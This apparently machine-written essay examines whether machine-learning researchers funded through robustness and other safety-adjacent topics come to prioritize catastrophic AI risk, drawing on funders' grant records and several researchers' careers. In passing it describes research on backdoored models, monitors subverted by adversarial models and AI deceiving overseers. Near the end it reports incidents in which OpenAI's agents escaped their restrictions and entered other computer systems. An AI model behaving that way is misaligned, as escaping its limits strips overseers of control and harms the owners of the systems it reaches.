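# Do researchers recruited through safety-adjacent topics come to prioritize catastrophic AI risk?

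## Recruiting machine-learning researchers through nearby safety topics

Catastrophic AI risk is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A community of researchers, funders and nonprofit organizations has grown around this worry since the early 2000s. It has tried to recruit machine-learning researchers, among others, because they build AI systems by training them on data and know how such systems fail. Many of these researchers regarded talk of superintelligent machines as science fiction. Some funders and organizers therefore invited them to work on topics that the profession already respected and that also seemed relevant to catastrophic risk, hoping that some would later work on catastrophic risk itself.

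*Field-building* is the insiders' term for work to increase the number and quality of people in a research field. Field-builders can use a *safety-adjacent framing*, in which they ask researchers to work on reliability, robustness or something similar without giving catastrophic risk as the reason, or a *candid framing*, in which they say that catastrophic risk is the reason for the work. The safety-adjacent invitation is presumably easier to accept, but there is little direct evidence on whether the people who accept it ever come to give catastrophic risk much weight.

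The standard example of a respectable topic is *adversarial robustness*, the ability of a model to behave correctly on inputs chosen to make it fail. A program that screens files for malicious software may catch nearly everything in its tests and still miss a virus whose author kept altering it until it got past. Much of the academic work studies a simpler version of this problem. An attacker takes an image x that the model classifies correctly and looks for a change δ such that the model gets x + δ wrong. The size of δ, measured by a mathematical norm, must stay below a fixed limit. Researchers can then compare defenses by how many images the model still classifies correctly under attack, and they can do this work without having an opinion about human extinction.

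### The 2015 open letter

The approach took a public form in January 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, brought about 80 AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics to a conference in Puerto Rico. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter that came out of the meeting, recommended more research to keep increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial", meaning that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The stated goal was for society to gain the benefits of AI while avoiding "potential pitfalls". The letter does not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence".

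By 11 January 2015, more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed an open letter on robust AI research, according to a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge (*Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015). The letter's page now counts 11,251 signatures. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leading figures in deep learning, signed it, as did Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who were already known for warning about superintelligence. Because all five were willing to sign the same text, we can infer very little from their signatures about what any of them believed.

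The longer paper behind the letter was franker. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) began with short-term matters such as unemployment, liability for self-driving cars, and four kinds of robustness research: verification (did I build the system right?), validity (did I build the right system?), security and control. It then covered the same four topics for the long term. Under control, the short-term problem is how a self-driving car hands the wheel back to a person, and the long-term problem is a system that avoids being switched off because it cannot finish its task once it is off. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark argued that the long-term research was justified even if the chance of AI surpassing people in most cognitive tasks was only "non-negligible", just as a modest chance of fire is enough to justify home insurance.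 A signatory who read only the letter would have seen a safety-adjacent framing and missed the paper's nearly candid discussion of long-term problems.

People who already worried about catastrophic risk saw the letter as a breakthrough with the profession. The Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford, was pleased to see its kind of research win "greater attention and acceptance in the AI community". In *2015*, the Future of Life Institute's review of its year, Conn (2015) reported that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference and that essentially everyone there had signed by its end. The only evidence offered for this change of mind is signatures on a mild text, some of them from people who were already persuaded. The Future of Life Institute kept its public tone mild, too. In *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research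 to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, the announcement of the 37 research grants that followed, Kumar (2015) quoted the institute's president, Max Tegmark, who dismissed killer-robot stories like the *Terminator* films as a distraction from "the real issues posed by future AI".

### The same topics for two audiences

A later, more deliberate version of this approach poses safety research as ordinary machine-learning problems, under the label *ML safety*. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, is among those who use the term. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) defined it as "ML research aimed at making the adoption of ML more beneficial", with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare events with very large effects. The paper listed four problems "ready for research": robustness, monitoring, alignment (building models that pursue human values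 that are hard to specify) and systemic safety, which covers wider hazards such as cyberattacks. Its illustrations came from familiar disasters, including the stock-market "Flash Crash" of 2010 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people.

Dan Hendrycks, the paper's first author, wrote in a 2022 series of posts with Thomas Woodside that much of the academic audience "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk", meaning the risk of destroying or permanently curtailing humanity's potential. The posts appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. They cover many of the same topics as the paper but give existential risk as a reason to work on them, which the paper had left out.

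Academic and forum readers got different arguments for adversarial robustness. Academic readers learned that attackers can fool intrusion detectors and malware filters. Forum readers were told that future developers may train one AI to score actions by how well they fit human values, and set a second AI to earn high scores. If the scoring model has weak spots, the second AI can find them and collect high scores for actions that nobody wants, much as the image attacker looks for δ, but with far more at stake. Hendrycks and Woodside also list a social motive, that adversarial robustness "is helpful for safety community building efforts".

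### The chain its supporters expect

Recruitment through nearby topics is expected to happen in five stages. A researcher takes up a respectable topic, such as malware filters, meets safety researchers through it, and hears the arguments about catastrophic risk. The arguments are then supposed to lead to a *topic shift*, a change in what the researcher works on, and finally to a *priority shift*, a change in how much weight the researcher gives to catastrophic risk when choosing work. Losses at each stage compound. If, to take made-up numbers, half the people at each stage go on to the next, about 6 of every 100 who take up the topic reach a priority shift. If four in five go on, about 41 do.

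Recruiting through an established topic may bring in nobody new. Hendrycks and Woodside gave adversarial robustness the lowest of their three ratings for neglectedness because many researchers were already working on it. Those researchers had their own benchmarks and their own reasons for doing the work, and a grant or workshop that adds the word "safety" may not change either.

Organizers tried to create contact between machine-learning researchers and people working on safety. Conn describes two dinners in the San Francisco Bay Area that brought machine-learning researchers together with the institute's grantees, and a booth at a large machine-learning conference where a staff member talked with hundreds of people about safety. Without such efforts, a grantee can take the money, publish at the usual conferences and never meet anyone who worries about extinction. Safety researchers can also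 isolate themselves. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers who worry about existential risk as having built their own intellectual ecosystem, away from academia.

**Exposure to the arguments.** The safety-adjacent framing may defeat its own purpose by keeping researchers from hearing the arguments about catastrophic risk. An organizer who leaves that risk out of the invitation to avoid putting people off has the same reason to leave it out of conversation at the event. Researchers who do hear the arguments may reject them. In 2008–09, a panel convened by the main American AI society considered the idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves. Its members reported "overall skepticism", though they wanted more research. A researcher who learns late that the stated reason for the invitation was not the main one may also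 feel manipulated and lose trust in the organizer.

A researcher can find the arguments about catastrophic AI risk convincing and still not change topics, because grants are for particular projects, students are halfway through their theses, and reviewers know the old benchmarks. Switching is easier when the new topic is close to the old one. Hendrycks and colleagues describe "backdoored" models that behave normally until a secret trigger appears, such as a face-recognition lock that opens for anyone wearing a certain piece of jewelry. Hendrycks and Woodside treat the same research as early practice for catching an AI that behaves well until it can no longer be stopped. A backdoor specialist could move from the first problem to the second without learning a new field, but could just as easily keep working on the first.

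**Priority shift.** Researchers may also change topic for money, for colleagues or because a problem is fashionable, and then change again when the money or fashion does. Field-builders hope they will keep choosing work that bears on catastrophic risk when other work would bring more money or better publications. This may not happen even if every earlier stage has gone well.

### Rival accounts

If a researcher joined a robustness program in 2016 and now describes her work as AI safety, the program is one of several possible explanations. Crediting it requires judging the *counterfactual*, or what she would have done without the grant, course or conversation.

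One possibility is *relabelling*, in which researchers describe work they would have done anyway as safety research. Much of the evidence for this suspicion comes from advocates of ML safety. Hendrycks and colleagues call robustness a long-standing challenge, so much of the work now labelled safety would exist without the label. Hendrycks and Woodside write that research on backdoors is "not commonly associated with safety" and see an opportunity to steer it toward addressing existential risk. If that fails, the introductions to the papers will change but the research won't.

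*Selection* means that a program's participants differed from other people before the program began. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), a paper by outside critics of the field, gives the best description of how this could happen. It describes a computer-science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums, decides on a career in reducing AI risk and only then takes a job building language models, which Ahmed and colleagues say approximates a very real path. The student becomes convinced of the risk before choosing a research topic, the reverse of the order in the supporters' chain. Hendrycks, for example, went into AI to reduce existential risk, although a list of his robustness papers would not show this. Ahmed and colleagues were writing about the safety community, not about robustness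 researchers who came to it from outside, so their account shows that selection is a real possibility but not how common it is among the people the field-builders were trying to reach.

The *background trend*, the movement of opinion across the whole profession, affects researchers whether or not a program reached them. Ahmed and colleagues report that ideas about existential risk entered the mainstream around 2022, helped by a large amount of philanthropic money, and soon appeared regularly in the news and in policy debates. Someone who joined a program in 2016 and grew worried by 2023 may have been influenced by this wider coverage rather than by the program. Comparing participants with similar researchers outside the program would help separate the program's effect from the background trend.

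Other writers would say that researchers' priorities don't need to shift, because adjacent work is useful whatever the researcher thinks about extinction. Russell and colleagues argue that tools for verifying today's software can remove whole classes of bugs from far more capable systems later. Hendrycks and Woodside call high reliability "necessary for safe superintelligence". In philosophy, *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) discusses a broad definition that counts any project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, catastrophic or not. On such a view, good robustness research is worth funding even if the researchers never come to prioritize catastrophic risk.

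How well this answer holds depends on which robustness research people do, and Hendrycks and Woodside list the objections fairly. Most studies use a few kinds of image distortion and ignore unforeseen attacks. Little seems to transfer from images to text, and current defenses make models considerably worse at their ordinary tasks. If only some of the work helps against catastrophic risk, someone has to identify it, and researchers who care about that risk seem more likely to do so well, so motive still matters, at least for whoever sets the research agenda.

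### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Evidence about whether researchers "moved into safety" can concern what they say they believe, what they work on, who employs them, or which problems they put first. These measures give different results for Hanna, a hypothetical researcher who accepted a grant in 2016 to work on adversarial images.

By 2023 her stated beliefs have changed. She tells a survey that she sees a one-in-ten chance of AI causing human extinction, well above what she would have said before the grant. Her papers are still about small distortions of images, with the same benchmarks and mostly the same co-authors, so a study of publications would find no change of topic. A study of career records would count her as a success because she has left her university for the safety team of a large AI company, but she moved for the salary and the computing power. When her manager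 lets her choose between a project on models that deceive their overseers and one that makes the company's photo search more reliable, she chooses photo search, as she did the last time he asked. She thinks the first project matters more for the world but enjoys the second more.

A funder could truthfully report that Hanna takes extinction seriously and works on a safety team even if the grant changed nothing about her research. Surveys can measure her beliefs, bibliographies show what she researches, and career pages show where she works. To learn whether she prioritizes catastrophic risk, an evaluator would have to find out what she turned down.

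## What funders reported about their safety-adjacent grants

Funders were well placed to find out whether this kind of recruitment worked. They read the proposals, received progress reports and could have asked researchers what they now thought about catastrophic risk. But most of what they published is about money, papers and plans.

### The 2015 grants

The best-documented case is the 37 grants that the Future of Life Institute made after its Puerto Rico conference. Elon Musk had promised the institute $10 million, about $6 million of it for this grant competition, which drew nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000 because it expected good proposals to go unfunded otherwise. GiveWell, the charity evaluator whose staff worked on Open Philanthropy's grant, published the reasons for it on its website in *Future of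 Life Institute grant* (2015).

Open Philanthropy saw this as the first competition that explicitly tried to fund mainstream academics to work on AI safety. Some grants supported familiar machine-learning topics. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, for example, led a project on anomaly detection. GiveWell lists it under work on systems meant to either perform well in unfamiliar situations or recognize that they should stop. Another grant went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit already focused on the dangers of superintelligence, for work on aligning superintelligent systems with human values. The 37 grants therefore went to both newcomers and people already concerned about these dangers, so a success rate for all 37 would be a poor measure of how the newcomers did.

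According to the 2015 write-up, grantees had to report to the institute once a year, and Open Philanthropy planned to track research output such as publications and conference presentations. It did not expect to know with confidence how well the projects were succeeding, because the benefits it hoped for lay in the long-term development of the field. It wanted to avoid rejecting talented applicants in a way that put them off safety research, but it announced no plan to ask successful or rejected applicants whether their views had changed.

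### The 2017 review

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) assessed the projects eighteen months after they began. It rests largely on the impressions of Daniel Dewey, who had helped the institute administer the competition and had since taken charge of Open Philanthropy's AI grants, and Howie Lempel, who had been Open Philanthropy's main contact for the competition. Both were frank about how much they didn't know, but they were assessing a project they had helped to run. The institute's staff read the text before it was published.

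Dewey thought that four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Nine others looked promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition. He had relatively low confidence in these judgements, because Open Philanthropy had not evaluated the projects in depth.

The staff were less positive about most of the rest. They thought at least some of the six policy and strategy projects were somewhat likely to have gone ahead without the money, and doubted that Open Philanthropy would have wanted to fund them directly. Eight grants went to people or organizations in the effective altruism community, which had taken up AI risk early, and the staff thought these recipients were also somewhat likely to have done similar work without the money. Two more supported the Center for Applied Rationality,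 a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, and its summer program. If none of these groups overlap, they total 29 projects, and the staff gave no comparable assessment of the other eight.

By this count, only the four and the nine, roughly a third of the total, could count as field-building successes. The staff did not explain what made a project good for field growth, so it is unclear in what sense even those thirteen succeeded. The staff also withheld most names to protect projects from "unwarranted reputational or other damage", so outsiders cannot look up the four best projects and see what their leaders did next.

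The review gives two figures from the Future of Life Institute, 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. The workshop figure includes events that grantees only took part in. Open Philanthropy offered both figures as a rough indication of how far researchers had been exposed to ideas about AI safety. They are a poor measure of that exposure, since a grantee can publish and go to workshops without hearing the arguments about catastrophic risk. Even if the arguments came up at all 87 workshops, the count doesn't show how many people heard them or how many of those were convinced.

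The staff believed that the competition had prompted AI researchers in adjacent fields to consider what they might do on safety, but were uncertain how large the effect had been. They did not say how many researchers were affected or describe any interviews or survey supporting the belief. This is the closest the review comes to addressing whether such researchers come to prioritize catastrophic risk. It concerns the topics researchers considered, and the review reports nothing about changes in their priorities.

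They also listed some indirect effects. The grants supported a workshop that Jacob Steinhardt, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, ran at the 2016 International Conference on Machine Learning, and the staff thought it had been good for the field. An official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Stuart Russell partly because of the 2015 open letter, and Russell then argued for including similar language in one of the foundation's calls for proposals. The staff also wondered whether the competition had influenced a military research program on explainable AI, though they had no specific information connecting the two. Such effects may matter a good deal, since government agencies can spend far more on a topic than the institute could. But they increase funding for the respectable topics, and researchers can respond to that for reasons other than concern about catastrophic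 risk.

The review considers the counterfactual more carefully than most documents of its kind, but it mostly focuses on which proposals would have received grants without Open Philanthropy's money. About eight projects were below the bar for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. In 2015, it thought the competition was very unlikely to have funded them without its help. By 2017, it thought it plausible that the institute would have funded some of them anyway and cut the budgets of others. Judging by the first-year reports, six of the eight seemed to be going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

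Dario Amodei, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, sat on the review panel. He spoke up for 11 proposals in the first round, of which 10 advanced and four eventually won grants. Open Philanthropy's staff largely credited their own involvement for those four grants. They thought their funding had contributed relatively little to the wider benefits, such as legitimacy and exposure, because the competition would have gone ahead without it.

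Even if all this is right, it doesn't show what would have happened to the researchers without the grants. A robustness researcher who was turned down might have found similar funding elsewhere (the 2015 write-up described this as fairly likely for some projects), dropped the idea, or become worried about AI by another route. The only judgement that bears on this is that nine projects probably depended on the competition, and it was made with low confidence and concerns the projects rather than the people.

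### Relabelling as the funder saw it

In its list of lessons, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had become "somewhat more concerned" about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety". It worried that the researchers would in practice continue work they would have done anyway, instead of identifying or solving open problems in AI control or reliability as it wanted. This concern about relabelling came from a funder that had read the applications and some of the progress reports.

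The competition's rules may have encouraged labs to propose work they were already doing. Some applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were unsure which kinds of research were eligible, and an applicant in that position may sensibly start from what the lab already does and write a new introduction. The grants were also small. Many ran for three years at an average of about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost, and the organizers had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. It is easier to top up an existing project with that much money than to start one in an unfamiliar area. Open Philanthropy did not draw this connection. It said only that the low costs were surprising and that it would look into them.

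GiveWell reports that some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, possibly because of pressure to keep budgets low, and that this may partly explain why deep learning was somewhat under-represented among the winners. If so, the competition lost some of the researchers field-builders had most reason to recruit, and those who stayed may have been the ones whose existing plans suited a small grant.

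The warning is more credible because a funder has little to gain from admitting that its grantees might be doing the same work under another name. But the staff called this only a "possibility" and gave no example or estimate of how many of the 37 projects it applied to, so the review can't show whether most or few safety-adjacent grants were relabelled. Relabelling also doesn't settle whether researchers come to prioritize catastrophic risk. A researcher who relabels an old project to win a grant may still go to the grantees' meetings and be persuaded there, and one who takes up a new safety problem may consider it no more important than other research problems.

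### The AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy's next large experiment with machine-learning researchers funded individuals instead of projects. The Open Phil AI Fellowship chose a new class of doctoral students every year from 2018 to 2022. Each received a stipend of $40,000 a year, tuition and fees, and $10,000 a year for research costs, until the end of the fifth year of the PhD. The money did not depend on the topic, so a student who wanted to work on game-playing programs had much less reason to present that work as safety research.

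In 2018, Open Philanthropy said that it had judged applicants to the fellowship on their academic record, technical skill, careful reasoning and "interest in making the long-term, large-scale impacts of AI a ...". Students could meet the last criterion without having already made those impacts a central focus. Once selected, fellows had a "broad mandate" to think about which research was most valuable and to act as they thought best, with no obligation to work on safety.

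Catherine, who worked in Open Philanthropy's technical AI program and gave only a first name, also wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the fellows were "mostly not early-career 'AI safety' researchers". Another commenter replied that, if so, the justification for funding them must be quite different. Open Philanthropy's stated purpose was to support promising researchers and build a community among them, with gatherings once or twice a year. If the community worked as intended, some fellows who arrived with other interests would move toward the funder's concerns on their own.

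The table gives the size of each class and, in the last column, the number of fellows whose biography on the class page contains some form of the word "align", as in "aligned with human values".

| Class | Fellows | Approximate funding | Applicants | Biographies with "align" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,245,000 | more than 180 | 0 |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | more than 175 | 1 |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | more than 380 | 1 |
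| 2021 | 5 | $1,300,000 | 397 | 1 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | not given | 7 |

For 2021, Open Philanthropy announced four fellows and $1,000,000 but listed five names. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, reported five fellows and $1,300,000, and the table uses its figures. Based on the table, the program supported 41 students at a cost of about $9 million.

The early fellowship classes mixed students working on safety-adjacent topics with students working on other things. The 2018 class included Noam Brown, who had built a poker program that beat top professionals, and Aditi Raghunathan, who wanted systems to be provably reliable in the presence of adversaries. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019) lists eight students, including Aidan Gomez, who worked on scaling neural networks toward trillions of parameters, and Andrew Ilyas, who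 worked on robustness. Its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* (2020) lists ten, including Cody Coleman, who was trying to make machine learning cheaper, and Dan Hendrycks. Counting Hendrycks as a success for the fellowship would be misleading, because he had already gone into AI to reduce existential risk.

By 2022, seven of the eleven biographies in Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* (2022) used the vocabulary of alignment. The biographies describe people at the start of their fellowships, so the funding cannot have caused this. These terms may have become more common among doctoral students, or the selectors may have begun to favor applicants already committed to alignment. The Future of Life Institute paid half the cost of five of the eleven fellowships, and four of those five fellows are among the seven. A crude word count cannot show which explanation is right,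 but it suggests that the program was reaching fewer outsiders in its last year than in its first.

The invitations also changed, or at least varied. UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications* (2020), a notice for graduate students in Santa Barbara, described the fellowship as open to people interested in "any research topic within AI". It mentioned "positive outcomes from transformative AI" but not catastrophe. Bergal's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021), a message to a mailing list for women in machine learning, likewise mentioned AI's long-term, large-scale impacts but not the risk. Students who followed these notices to the program's own pages would have seen "significant risks" mentioned in the announcements of the classes of fellows.

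In the final version of its *AI Fellowship* page, Open Philanthropy said it was particularly worried about global catastrophic risks from advanced AI, including human extinction. It asked applicants to explain in a two-page statement how their work related to that concern. The selectors thought that "motivations and reasoning can be more indicative" than research plans. Applicants did not have to follow the plans they described and could switch freely to other topics within AI and machine learning.

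This design could have produced unusually good evidence of what researchers cared about. The fellows had guaranteed money and no assigned topic, so their choice of research could reflect their own interests much more freely than a choice made under a project grant, which shows what the funder would pay for. Open Philanthropy had each fellow's statement of motives from the start and planned to meet the fellows regularly, so it could have asked the same questions again at the end of the PhD.

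It appears never to have published a review of the fellowship's outcomes. The page says only that the program is on pause until further notice. The class pages list fellows' names and starting interests, which others can use to trace their careers, but not whether any fellow later gave catastrophic risk more weight.

The Future of Life Institute's newer fellowships have left a similar gap, although they explicitly invite people to work on existential safety. On its *Fellowships* page, the institute says that its fellows since 2021 have made "a deep and lasting impact" and joined leading institutions, but it gives no figures. It is not taking applications in fall 2026 while it reassesses the program, and it has set no date for a decision.

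### Later calls that name the problem

Funders have also moved toward directly asking machine-learning researchers for alignment work. In April 2022, Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) announced $14,459,002 for projects that could help people understand and make progress on alignment. It lists 24 recipients, most at universities, under headings such as measuring risks, better human feedback, and truthful and honest AI.

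Naming the subject of a grant makes it harder for recipients to take the money and ignore the problem, but it doesn't show that their priorities had changed. Ruth Fong, who entered the 2018 fellowship class interested in understanding the internal representations of neural networks, is listed as a researcher at Princeton. David Bau of Northeastern University later received another $562,128 from Open Philanthropy to interpret large language models. Repeat funding shows that a funder valued the research. The award page reports no outcomes and has no information on which recipients were new to alignment or whether they stayed with it.

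Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) was larger and described the risk more bluntly. It told researchers that AI systems might pursue goals nobody gave them and harm people in the process, and that avoiding this would become "existential" as systems grew more capable. Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months. It listed 21 research areas, starred its eight favorites, and marked three with a dagger to warn applicants that the bar would be high.

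Robustness did well in this ranking. Under "adversarial machine learning", four of the five areas had stars:

- finding inputs that lead language models to pursue forbidden goals, whether or not anyone intends it
- testing whether systems for monitoring AI would hold up against models that were trying to subvert them
- planting backdoors in models to see whether safety methods catch or remove them
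- finding alternatives to adversarial training, the standard practice of training a model on attacks

The unstarred area was robust unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model so thoroughly that nobody can recover it. Half of all the favorites came from the part of the field that had long been the respectable way to enter it.

The funder, however, wanted something different from the usual robustness paper. For work on forbidden goals, the detailed guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), favors misbehavior that arises when nobody is trying to provoke it over misbehavior that an attacker causes. Inputs that only cause a model to make mistakes, as the small change δ does to an image classifier, do not meet the criteria for that area. Projects in general had to study language models or offer insights that might transfer to them. Criteria this specific are a sensible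 defense against relabelling, because a lab that had been using image benchmarks would have to change its experiments, not just its introduction, to meet them.

A change of research topic is weak evidence of a change in priorities. A specialist in adversarial attacks might move to language models because the interesting attacks are now there, with $40 million in funding as a further attraction. Open Philanthropy encouraged people who had "barely thought about" these topics to apply, and reported that over the last few years it had seen "many researchers switch into safety research" and produce impactful work. This is the most direct claim by a funder that researchers make the hoped-for move into safety. But it appears in a document meant to attract applicants, without numbers, names or a description of the researchers' earlier work. Even if accurate, it describes changes of topic and does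 not show what the researchers came to prioritize.

Other governments and companies have since joined in. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. It announced the first grants, and a total of £27 million available, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and chose 60, in fields that include mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Some of the recipients therefore differ greatly from the usual recruits. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, for instance, will apply the theory of rules and incentives to the control of AI systems.

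One of the projects the institute singles out shows why a funder cannot identify relabelling from a proposal alone. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford will work with a method for training neural networks that Silverstein helped develop and whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. They plan to test it at a larger scale and find out whether it can steer training toward aligned solutions. They could make a real contribution to alignment with an unusual tool, or they could get interesting scaling results and never give the steering much attention. A funder could tell which had happened from how they pursued the steering work and what they chose to work on after the grant ended.

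UK AISI has not yet reported on newcomers' later work, which is reasonable for a first round. Its announcement also mentions no plan to ask newcomers, before and after their grants, how much weight they give to the risks that led the institute to fund them.

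## Where robustness researchers went after their grants

Around 2020 and 2021, Open Philanthropy made grants to machine-learning researchers who studied adversarial robustness. They are a useful group to follow because Open Philanthropy chose them before anyone knew how their careers would turn out. An evaluator who started instead from today's safety researchers with a background in robustness would miss the grantees who continued their earlier work.

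Open Philanthropy described nearly all of these grants as supporting research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety", which makes them easy to identify. It counted several among its highlights of 2020 and announced more, at MIT and Tübingen, in its July 2021 newsletter. Wieland Brendel's grant was described as supporting "robustness" in general. Robin Jia's, according to Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*, also covered out-of-distribution generalization, which is how well a model performs on data unlike its training data.

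| Researcher | University | Career stage | Amount | Grant notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | professor | $1,430,000 | Good Ventures |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | early career | $730,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | early career | $590,000 | Good Ventures |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | early career | $330,792 | Good Ventures |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | professor | $330,000 | Good Ventures |
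| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | professor | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | professor | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | early career | $320,000 | Good Ventures |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | professor | $300,000 | Good Ventures |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | early career | $265,000 | Good Ventures |
| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | postdoc | $87,829 | Open Philanthropy |

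These eleven grants total about $5 million, nearly all of it spread over three years. Madry's grant accounts for more than a quarter of the money, and the five established professors together received just over half. Shibani Santurkar received a twelfth grant.

The people the money was most likely to influence are probably not named in the table. University grants often pay for doctoral students, who are still choosing a research program, while established professors already have one. Good Ventures' *University of California Santa Cruz — Adversarial Robustness Research (2023)* records that when Open Philanthropy renewed its support for Xie in January 2023, the $114,000 was for the salaries and other costs of two graduate students, whom it does not name. If one of those students became worried about catastrophic risk and built a career on it, a study of the twelve named grantees would miss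 it.

### What the funder was hoping for

The notices give a technical purpose for each grant and place it within Open Philanthropy's work on "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence", so the funder's motive was public. Nothing in them suggests that Open Philanthropy expected grantees to change their minds. Staff at Berkeley reviewed the notices for Song's and Wagner's grants before publication, so the university knew which program the money came from. A grantee could have learned the funder's reasons in a few minutes of reading, though the terms didn't require it.

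Open Philanthropy explained its thinking at more length when it gave Stanford $100,000 for research on machine-learning security by Dan Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramer. It expected excellent work in this area to be very important for AI safety, because the work tests how learned models behave in the worst case. It also expected more funding for such areas to move the field in a good direction, and called the grant "a small nudge". This theory was about which topics attract funding and talent, so it could prove right even if no researcher changed their views on extinction risk.

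The same funder did state a recruitment aim for another grant. In 2021 it gave Percy Liang's group at Stanford $1.5 million for work on safety and alignment. According to Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)*, it hoped the money would also "build a pipeline for younger researchers to work on AI alignment". The robustness notices include no such aim. If few of the robustness grantees came to prioritize catastrophic risk, that would be stronger evidence that field-builders' hopes were misplaced than that the grants failed in their stated purpose.

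### Five careers

Raghunathan's record shows the most continuity, since Open Philanthropy funded her three times for much the same interest. She was already interested in robustness when she joined the 2018 fellowship class, and the robustness grant supported her as a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley. After she became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, Open Philanthropy gave her another $343,235 over three years for research on adversarial examples, the inputs that robust models are supposed to withstand. Xie's second grant was also for adversarial robustness. Neither renewal shows a topic shift, at least in the research Open Philanthropy funded.

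Kolter's career changed much more. He heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon. In August 2024 he joined OpenAI's board, where he chairs the safety and security committee. Fortune (2025) reported that the four-member committee could stop OpenAI from releasing a system it judged unsafe. Kolter also co-founded Gray Swan AI, an AI security company.

He publicly describes the role as broader than catastrophic risk. "We're not just talking about existential concerns here," he told the Associated Press in an interview carried by Fortune. He explained that the committee deals with the whole range of safety and security problems that come with widely used AI. Existential risk is therefore among his responsibilities, but we can't tell from this how much weight he gives it or whether it influenced his decision to take the post. As of September 2026, he had not commented publicly on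 the incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped their restrictions and got into other computer systems, according to Сизов (2026), *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian news report that draws on TechCrunch. The chair of a board committee may have many reasons to keep quiet, so his silence is weak evidence about his priorities.

Song has made the plainest statement about extinction. She signed the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, which holds that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organizers confirmed signatures by e-mail or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. Her signature is much better evidence of concern about catastrophic risk than a signature on the 2015 open letter, which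 never mentioned extinction. But the statement is about what the world should prioritize, and she may choose her own projects on other grounds. It also doesn't show when or why she came to this view.

Madry, who held the largest grant, moved into a company role concerned with catastrophic risk. In October 2023, OpenAI announced that he would lead Preparedness, a new team that would assess its models for dangers such as help with biological weapons. In July 2024, the company moved him to other work. Researchers tracking careers would have counted him as a striking success in early 2024, but a year later they would have had to decide whether he still counted.

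### Three counts of the same people

An evaluator reporting how many of the twelve grantees "moved into catastrophic-risk work" might count those who have publicly endorsed making extinction risk a priority. Song meets that criterion, but the interview isn't enough to qualify Kolter, because acknowledging existential concerns as part of a committee's business is weaker than calling them a priority.

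Next she tries counting by employer. This excludes Song, who is a professor at Berkeley. Madry qualifies for the months when he ran Preparedness. Kolter is harder to classify because his main employer is a university, but his position at an AI company gives him more power over safety than most of its full-time safety staff have. If board seats count, her total is two.

Counting by technical content gives a very different answer. If robustness counts as safety research, all twelve qualify, but they already qualified when they received the grants, so the figure can't be an effect of the funding. If robustness doesn't count, none of them qualified at the start, and a grantee can qualify only by leaving the topic the grant paid for.

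The evaluator could therefore defend reporting one in twelve, two in twelve or all twelve. The two lower figures are minimums, because they are based on what Song, Kolter and Madry have publicly said or done, and any of the other nine may have signed a statement or taken a post that would raise the count. None of the three figures measures whether anyone's priorities changed.

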